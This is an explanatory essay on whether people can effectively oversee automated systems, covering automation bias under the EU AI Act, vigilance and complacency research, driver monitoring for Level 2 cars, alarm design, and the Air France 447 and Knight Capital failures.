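According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard on human oversight is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many files a benefits officer can properly review in an hour.

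### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14(4)(b), which requires enabling awareness of automation bias, is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias named in the Act, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. A European Parliament opinion had cited experiments and warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to refine their skills, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

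The duty explicitly falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, training and the social environment also contribute to automation bias, and the deployer controls most of these. If a reviewer accepts bad recommendations because they have 200 files to finish by five o'clock, better instructions from the provider won't help much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers implicitly share the duty, because the training and support they must provide under Article 26 should take account of the automation bias named in Article 14. They call this reading plausible, but a court could disagree.

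Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty to enable awareness of automation bias just by including a paragraph warning that people tend to trust computers too much, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias, and that regulators should assess whether those measures work. This is the more sensible aim, but it stretches the meaning of "aware". A lighter workload may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and an overseer who knows about the bias may still be too busy to check the system's output.

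Proving a breach would be hard, because a single wrong decision cannot show automation bias. The reviewer may have examined the case carefully and made an honest mistake. Establishing bias usually takes many decisions, preferably made under experimental conditions, and re-running an oversight process as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that overseers received or the time stamps on their decisions. A log showing that an overseer spent four seconds on each refusal would be useful evidence of haste, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

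Proving that an overseer is biased toward a system's output also requires some idea of the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the provider of a hiring system treats its results as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, because EU discrimination law does not bind overseers to the provider's threshold and selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the machine, or may have judged that the sample is too small to show unfairness.

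Efforts to counter automation bias can also make overseers too distrustful. A provider could protect itself by expressing doubt about every output, leading overseers to reject good recommendations along with bad ones. This would harm the deployer and the people subject to the decisions. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite error, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may reflect a preference for human mistakes over a transfer of power to machines.

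Some systems are exempt from Article 14's oversight duty. A provider can assess its own product and conclude that it is not high-risk because, for instance, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can lead people to defer to a tool meant only to support their decisions, so that the tool effectively makes them. The exemption therefore depends partly on people resisting this bias. Article 14 warns about it but does not apply to exempt systems.

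EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score was decisive for the loan decision, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with both AI Act articles and still be making automated decisions. The Dutch regulator's guidance similarly expects assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Approval by someone who never seriously considered refusing may therefore not count as a human decision under data protection law.

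### The conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four necessary conditions for oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks.

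Overseers can have the power to change an automated decision without being able or free to use it, as happened in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a jobseeker's category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

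Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why overseers' intentions matter. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many approved notices without proper review. Articles 14 and 26 have provisions on the means, information and authority overseers need, but neither addresses an employer whose targets make careful oversight bad for an overseer's career.

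The four conditions do not include time or skill, although the EDPS makes recommendations on both elsewhere in the paper. An overseer could meet all four and still fail because the decision took effect in three seconds. The conditions are best read as a minimum, since the EDPS calls them necessary but does not claim they are sufficient.

Its follow-up, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), is more concrete. It suggests that EU institutions periodically test how operators decide without the system, measure their average reaction time and set a maximum workload per shift. It also suggests that the institutions plant errors in the system's output and record how quickly and accurately operators respond. Operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But the checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it is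 not a formal test of compliance.

The EDPS also advises institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is sensible, but overseers who rarely intervene get little practice, the problem Bainbridge described. The tests without the system therefore matter more, but they are voluntary.

### How precise should the law be?

There is a good case for leaving duties open-ended. The AI Act covers everything from exam marking to machinery, and no single response time could suit them all. Five seconds would be too short for reviewing a benefits claim and too long for stopping a runaway trading program. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing specific measures for every system in advance would miss important differences in context. Research also changes faster than legislation, so they propose that the standards refer to the current state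 of research on how people work with AI. A fixed number can also become a target, so that a car maker that has met a ten-second rule has less reason to find out whether its drivers need fifteen.

Open wording also has drawbacks, which affect some parties more than others. A provider can choose the plausible reading that is cheapest to follow, such as printing a warning, while a driver may learn what "obvious circumstances" meant only when a judge explains it after a crash. Vague duties are also hard to enforce. Automation bias, for example, is difficult to prove. Wording that refers to the state of research would help regulators keep up with the evidence, but expert witnesses would then argue over some of the uncertainty.

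Most arguments for flexibility concern how people should oversee a system, and they are much weaker as reasons for not asking whether people can do so. A law could let each organisation choose its own methods while requiring it to state which failures its overseers must catch, how much time they will have, and what evidence shows that they usually succeed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A benefits office could run a modest version of this test by slipping some wrong recommendations into an ordinary week's files and counting how many the reviewers catch.

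## Whether people notice that an automated system has failed

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch by inserting signals into long monitoring tasks and counting how many they miss. During the Second World War, British airmen on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

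Mackworth's Clock Test simulated a radar display. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the person watching had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

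Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching is about right on timing, but it suggests a sharper drop than Mackworth measured. A lookout who has lost a tenth of their accuracy is still useful if a missed signal will recur, but much less so if the first miss causes a crash.

### Why people miss more as a watch goes on

A watcher has to decide whether each faint event is strong enough to report. Signal detection theory separates how well the person can tell signals from other events (sensitivity) from how much evidence they demand before reporting one (the criterion). Sensitivity is

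d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of other events they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 84 per cent of signals and 16 per cent of other events, which gives a d′ of 2. An hour later the figures are 69 and 7 per cent. The watcher is missing nearly twice as many signals, but d′ is still 2. Their eyes are as good as before, and they have become more reluctant to speak up.

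This reluctance can be reasonable. After a long stretch with almost no events, a flicker on the screen is probably nothing. Many studies have traced the decrement to such a stricter criterion, and the review chapter concludes that true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those where events come fast and the signal is hard to make out. Researchers still dispute whether the criterion or sensitivity changes. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount that two teams published opposite answers in 1963, and they note that false reports are so rare in many experiments that claims of lost sensitivity are open to challenge. They also revive a simpler explanation from the same year, that people stop attending to the display for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, whether or not there is a signal, so the averaged results look much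 like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for rules that simply tell an operator to stay alert. Feedback is hard to provide in a real job, because nobody can tell an operator about a missed failure unless something else caught it or someone planted it.

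People may detect faults more or less reliably in real jobs than in laboratory watches. The classic curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, whereas a plant operator may wait months for a serious fault. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Real displays are also richer than a single pointer, which may help. In experiments by Adams and colleagues in the 1960s, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all. But when Jerison gave people three displays, their performance fell from the very first signal. Practice may also help. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they recognised the signals automatically, after which their performance held steady. Such training, like Bainbridge's emergency drills, helps only with signals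 known in advance.

The watchers Adams studied did not get worse over time, but they missed many signals throughout. For a duty to intervene, the overall detection rate matters more than whether it declines. An operator who catches 60 per cent of failures from start to finish has no vigilance decrement but still cannot meet a duty to catch 90 per cent.

### The complacency experiment

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to rely on. A separate problem, called automation complacency, is that people don't sufficiently check automation that has usually worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they called the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier account by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the main experiment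 in detail.

Twenty-four adults worked at a simulated flight display, using a joystick to keep a target centred and pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while an automated system monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the system detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key.

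For one group of participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the job by hand.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven, people with the variable automation caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate with constant automation stayed low. When the experimenters shut the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

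Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people make up their minds early about a machine that behaves consistently and then stop questioning it. Unexpectedly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group, so people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. The experiment therefore shows that steady automation is harder to monitor than erratic automation, but not that 99 per cent reliability is worse than 90.

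The case against highly reliable automation rests more on vigilance research. People detect more signals when signals are frequent, and training with frequent signals helps even when signals later become rare. Operators of very reliable automation rarely see failures, so they get neither advantage. Such automation is also consistent, because a machine that nearly always works can't vary much in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would persist at reliabilities between 99 and 100 per cent, but the best automation they tested missed one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

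"Complacency" may also be an unfair word. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. A participant who glanced at the gauges now and then was arguably doing as instructed. The instructions may help explain why the constant group caught so few failures, but not the gap between the groups, who had the same instructions and did equally well on the other two jobs. When the gauges were the only job, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. So the problem arose when people had other tasks, as pilots generally do and drivers with a phone can.

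The constant group worked with imperfect automation for a hundred minutes without learning to check it, perhaps partly because they never found out what they had missed. A gauge that nobody corrected reset itself after ten seconds. A driver who misses a failure may crash, but most lapses of attention on the road also have no consequences, because nothing goes wrong while the driver is looking away.

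### Drivers who only have to watch

Millions of people do a job like the one in the experiment when they drive Level 2 cars. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review by the National Centre for Social Research, covers 59 studies of such systems, including 30 in real vehicles and 21 in simulators. Only one was done in the UK. Together, the studies suggest that drivers are less attentive and less aware of the traffic with the system on than when they drive by hand.

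In a simulator study by Eddine and colleagues (2024), drivers spent more time looking at billboards when the automation was on, and were more likely to recognise them afterwards. Morando and colleagues (2021) followed experienced users on real roads and found that their gaze dropped towards the centre of the dashboard immediately after they switched the system on. By contrast, Shutko and colleagues (2018) found that Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89 per cent of the time while Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, was active. That average is reassuring, but it still means drivers looked away for more than six minutes in every hour. It also doesn't show how long each glance lasted, which matters because a single six-second glance is far more dangerous than six glances of one second.

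Some studies found no loss of engagement. Several of these recorded drivers' brain activity on real roads and saw little difference between manual and Level 2 driving. But the participants were new to the automation, and people watch new things closely. Dunn and colleagues (2021) tracked drivers over 20 months and found that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, with the system on as with it off. Drivers unfamiliar with the system tended to do this less. Experience doesn't seem to keep drivers watching, although Walker and colleagues (2018) found that time on the road gave them a more accurate idea of what the car could not handle.

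Greenlee and colleagues (2022) tested whether drivers who are trying to watch for hazards can keep doing so. In their simulator, drivers had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely from vehicles that had stopped dangerously. As the drive went on, drivers using the automation got worse at this and reported more hazards that weren't there, while drivers steering by hand made fewer of these false reports. If the drivers using automation had only become more reluctant to report hazards, their false reports would have fallen too, so they seem to have become less able to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This is the more worrying of the two explanations for the vigilance decrement.

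Failures are hardest to notice when the system stops helping and the car carries on as before. The Department for Transport describes an Australian road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020) in which drivers repeatedly believed that the car was still steering after it had gone back to manual control. Landry and colleagues (2022) found that some drivers had switched the system off themselves by nudging the steering wheel or bumping a stalk. In a French simulator study of Renault employees, Cahour and colleagues (2021) found that 38 per cent of drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not realise that the system could disengage, and ignored the signal or took it for something else.

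Cahour and colleagues also compared driving with hands on and off the wheel. With hands off, drivers felt more like passengers, reacted later and strayed further into other lanes. This lends some support to requiring hands on the wheel, even though drivers can't sense traffic through their hands. But drivers often ignore this requirement. In Morando's study, drivers let go of the wheel as soon as Autopilot was on and kept their hands off throughout, although the system required them to hold it.

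### What driver monitoring can detect

Cars can check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel with sensors that detect touch or with a torque sensor in the steering, which measures the small turning forces that hands apply. A torque sensor can miss a relaxed grip, and a weight hung on the wheel can fool it. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes and head measure attention more directly, because someone can hold the wheel while reading a message.

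UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations' approval standard for Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. In its original text, the car must give a visual request within five seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel, or within ten if the system can confirm that the driver's eyes are still on the driving task. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within ten seconds after that, which can be half a minute after the driver let go.

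The limits for a driver who looks away are shorter. The table gives the latest time for each stage at speeds above 10 km/h. The distances are for a car that stays at 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask for eyes on the road | 180 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 290 metres |
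| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 470 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin a safe stop | 650 metres |

A manufacturer can act sooner or skip stages, but a driver can still cover 180 metres without looking at the road before the car has to warn them. The warnings would interrupt a long lapse, like that of the safety driver who was looking down before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but they would do little to help a driver if a lorry ahead brakes two seconds after the driver looks away.

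Repeated short glances are harder to regulate. A driver who looks away for four seconds, back for one, and away again spends 80 per cent of the time not watching and never reaches the five-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for this but leaves the details to them. The system might warn the driver immediately, for example, or require a longer look at the road before it counts the driver as attentive again. The minimum look is 200 milliseconds, which is hardly enough time to work out what the traffic is doing.

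Monitoring can establish that a driver's eyes are on the road, but the driver's mind may still wander. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Researchers come closer to measuring it by giving drivers a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and timing their responses. Using this method, Biondi and colleagues (2024) found that vigilance fell more with Level 2 automation than in manual driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017) asked drivers how alert they felt and found no effect of automation. The two studies differed in other ways, but drivers' own reports seem to be a poor measure of their mental state. In a small road study by Stapel and colleagues (2019), drivers rated supervising the car as no harder than driving it, or easier, but their response times indicated a heavier mental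 load when supervising.

Camera monitoring is still worth having because it can detect a driver who never looks up, and who will therefore miss nearly everything. But a driver who passes the camera's test may still not notice a failure.

### Alarms and their failures

If people are bad at spotting rare, faint signals, the obvious remedy is to make the signals easier to notice, and vigilance research supports this. Over a long watch, people detect sounds more reliably than sights, and they do better still when they can both see and hear a signal. They also miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. A daydreaming operator who might miss a slight drift on a gauge will probably hear an alarm.

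But an alarm is also automation, and people can become complacent about it. The automation in Parasuraman's experiment was in effect an alarm system. A red light came on when it detected a malfunction, and a green light, indicating that all was well, stayed on when it missed one. Operators who rely on an alarm take silence as evidence of safety. Case reviewers do the same when they pass over a file because the software has not flagged it, which is a form of automation bias.

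The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that a Level 2 system is working than drivers may think. UNECE requires the system only to "aim" to detect when it has reached its limits. If there are limits it cannot detect, the manufacturer must list them and satisfy the approval authority that the inability to detect them does not make the system unsafe. The law allows for failures without an alarm by relying on the driver to keep watching, but this is the kind of vigilance that drivers find hardest to sustain.

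Making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, the same trade-off that a human watcher faces in choosing a criterion. How far people should believe an alarm depends on how common real failures are:

P(failure | alarm) = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the probability of a failure, H is the probability that the alarm sounds when there is one, and F is the probability that it sounds when there isn't. If a car's automation fails on one trip in 10,000, and its alarm sounds on 99 per cent of those trips and 1 per cent of the others, a million trips will produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. A driver who hears the alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of facing a real failure. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable but don't change the alarm, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

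Drivers who learn from experience to ignore this alarm are being sensible, and telling them to take every warning seriously will probably work no better than Mackworth's urging did. For half the alarms in the original car to be genuine, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 trips without losing true ones. If they can't, the alarm should prompt drivers to do something easy and safe, such as look at the road, because a false alarm that makes a driver brake hard on a motorway can cause a crash.

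Alarms can also arrive all at once. A single fault in a plant may disturb many connected readings, each with its own alarm. An operator who needs three seconds to read each message will take two minutes to read 40, and by then the important one may be out of date. Bainbridge proposed having some analysis sort the alarms first. UNECE similarly requires cars to rank simultaneous messages by urgency and prioritize emergency systems such as automatic braking. This is manageable in a car, where the manufacturer can list every message in advance. In a large plant, the designers would have to rank combinations of faults they have never seen together, and a wrong ranking could put the most important alarm too far down the list.

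## Whether people understand the situation in time to act

An operator who hears an alarm still has to work out what caused it and what will happen next. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who is out of the loop, meaning they lack current knowledge of a process because automation has been controlling it, may respond to an alarm at once and still not know what to do. Endsley lists detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate parts of the out-of-the-loop problem.

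### When an expert system stops working

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether automation reduces understanding. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored knowledge. There were five levels of automation:

- the person decided without help;
- the system recommended a choice and the person decided;
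- the system chose, but needed the person's consent;
- the system chose and went ahead unless the person vetoed it;
- the system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand and had lower situation awareness. These effects were smaller with intermediate levels of automation. People using the automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task.

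This is a different problem from complacency. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed failures while they were busy with other jobs, but Endsley and Kiris gave their participants only one task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, and they remember the comparison, but they can follow every step of a computer's choice without making that comparison. Bainbridge had made a similar point about the working knowledge of manual operators.

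### Does more automation make recovery worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a function, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, which runs from −1 (performance always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises).

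Performance generally improved with more automation while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 studies), but worsened with more automation after a complete breakdown (−0.34 across the nine studies that measured this). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

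Onnasch and colleagues found a much steeper trade-off in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation between this shift and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever recovery matters. The advice fits the navigation experiment, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown and both were by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

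The studies behind the averages also disagree a lot. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied a dynamic control task in which more automation went with better situation awareness and made almost no difference to recovery. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A correlation of −0.34 therefore can't show whether people took two seconds longer to recover or two minutes. The measure of situation awareness was also partly circular, because it sometimes counted errors, such as following bad advice, as evidence of lost awareness.

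Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that results from simple tasks are therefore a poor basis for predicting what people will do in a control room.

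Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation (DOA) had made no difference in the simulator but argued that the simulation and its measures limited what anyone could conclude. The objection is fair in principle, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, particularly if few expert crews are available to take part. But the original claim still needs positive evidence from people who know the plant before it can be applied to control rooms.

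Experts may well keep enough understanding of a process to recover when a student would not. They may also have colleagues to consult and better displays. The 18 experiments and the nuclear study can't replace a test of a particular intervention duty with the people who will hold the job. The trade-off is a good reason to run that test, especially when the automation chooses actions.

### Air France 447

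On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The aircraft had stalled, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and lost much of their lift. To recover from a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose.

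| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft begins to roll right | The pilot flying takes control, steers left and raises the nose |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly | The other co-pilot asks "What is that?" |
| 11 | Speed displays are wrong | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of speeds, then reads failure messages in a disorganised way |
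| 20–31 | The aircraft climbs towards 37,000 feet | The other co-pilot asks several times for a descent |
| 31 | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continues |
| 46 | A stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds | The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
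| About 100 | The aircraft is at 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain has just returned |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The instruments had mostly recovered within a minute. BEA thought it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft by the time the captain came back. The co-pilots therefore probably had less than 100 seconds to save it, and nearly half of that time had passed before the long stall warning began.

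### Confusion or lack of practice?

The opening seconds look mainly like a handling problem. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from side to side to control the roll, and pulled the nose up sharply. BEA attributed these excessive movements to surprise, a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and controls that responded in an unfamiliar way. Neither co-pilot had trained in flight for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude, expecting the warning and with their response prepared.

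Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for why the pilot flying kept the nose up. BEA found several possible reasons, including that he was absorbed in controlling the roll or had earlier wanted to climb out of the cloud. He may also have feared the aircraft was flying too fast. A message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and his training had associated the shaking he probably felt with excessive speed as well as a stall. About 50 seconds into the long stall warning, he said he had the impression they "have speed", and then cut the thrust to idle. These are inferences about what he was thinking, since neither pilot mentioned the stall warning.

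Crews on other flights had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise. BEA found that almost all those who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant, and that none of the crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Yet they had not strayed seriously from their flight paths. Misunderstanding the failure was therefore common but usually survivable. It became fatal on Air France 447 because the aircraft climbed, which used up its speed.

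Better handling would probably have prevented the stall, but once the stall had begun, the crew also needed to recognise it. The problems of handling and understanding made each other worse. Controlling the aircraft left the pilot flying with too little attention for diagnosis, and his colleague turned back to the failure messages before the flight path was stable. BEA concluded that safety planning was based on a crew first controlling the aircraft and then finding the right procedure, and that failure at the first step had prevented the second. Anyone who assumed that handling and understanding were independent would have overestimated this crew's chances.

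The captain's return shows that someone who arrives late may be able to do little to help. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he would have had to ask what had happened over the previous minute and a half while two warnings sounded and the aircraft fell 1,000 feet every six seconds.

### Modes and conflicting indications

Automated systems often have several modes, which change what the system does with the same instruction. Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. Endsley gives a possible example from 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses only about 900 feet a minute. A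 pilot who checks the number but not the mode could miss a descent nearly four times as fast as intended.

On Air France 447, the confusion may have involved the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer. They disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later reappeared without anyone switching them back on. By then their vertical mode had changed, and they guided the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute instead of returning to the cruising altitude. Neither co-pilot called out the change. BEA thought the crossbars had probably influenced the pilot flying. He may have believed that following them would keep the aircraft level.

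The flight controls had also changed mode when the aircraft lost reliable speed readings. An A330 normally prevents its pilot from stalling it, but the new mode did not. The other co-pilot read the mode change aloud. If the pilot flying did not take this in, he may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall, and a stall warning would then have made no sense to him.

Automatic compensation also removed a clue that the aircraft was slowing. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to keep pulling the stick further back, so its position gives some idea of the aircraft's speed. The A330's controls made the adjustment instead, moving a surface on the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. BEA thought the missing feedback could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching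 stall. The autopilot in Strauch's Boeing 747 case hid an engine failure in a similar way. When automation compensates until it reaches its limit, the operator has to take over at the worst moment, without having seen the problem develop.

The stall warning could also mislead the crew during the fall. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Anyone judging the controls by their immediate effect would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose helped.

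Better cockpit information could have prevented some of this, even with the same pilots. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about it. Instead, the display showed a changing list of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. BEA also recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which would have given the crew a way to check whether the stall warning was genuine.

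### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, could have stopped their automated system, but they tried to repair it while it was running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012, technicians installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. A marked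 order reaching the eighth server would therefore set off a stream of trades with nothing to end it.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Someone who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missing installation before the market opened at 9:30. Most of the time available to act had therefore passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

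When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from. Their main monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and gave no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

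Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Marked orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which spread the problem from one server to eight. Removing the latest change is a sensible response to most software failures, but the team had wrongly blamed the new code for this one.

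In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Even a two-minute discussion of whether to disconnect would have allowed about 180,000 more trades.

### Stopping before the diagnosis

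Knight's staff could have decided to disconnect the router without knowing about the eighth server, as long as they knew that the router was making unwanted trades and that stopping it was safer than letting it run. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident and should have given its technologists clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, it was natural to look for the cause. An unnecessary shutdown would also have been costly, because the router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares.

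A rule can let people stop a system before they know what went wrong. Knight's unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic control could have enforced the limit in that time, but a person could not. A person following an instruction to disconnect whenever the account was far over its limit could still have prevented most of the loss.

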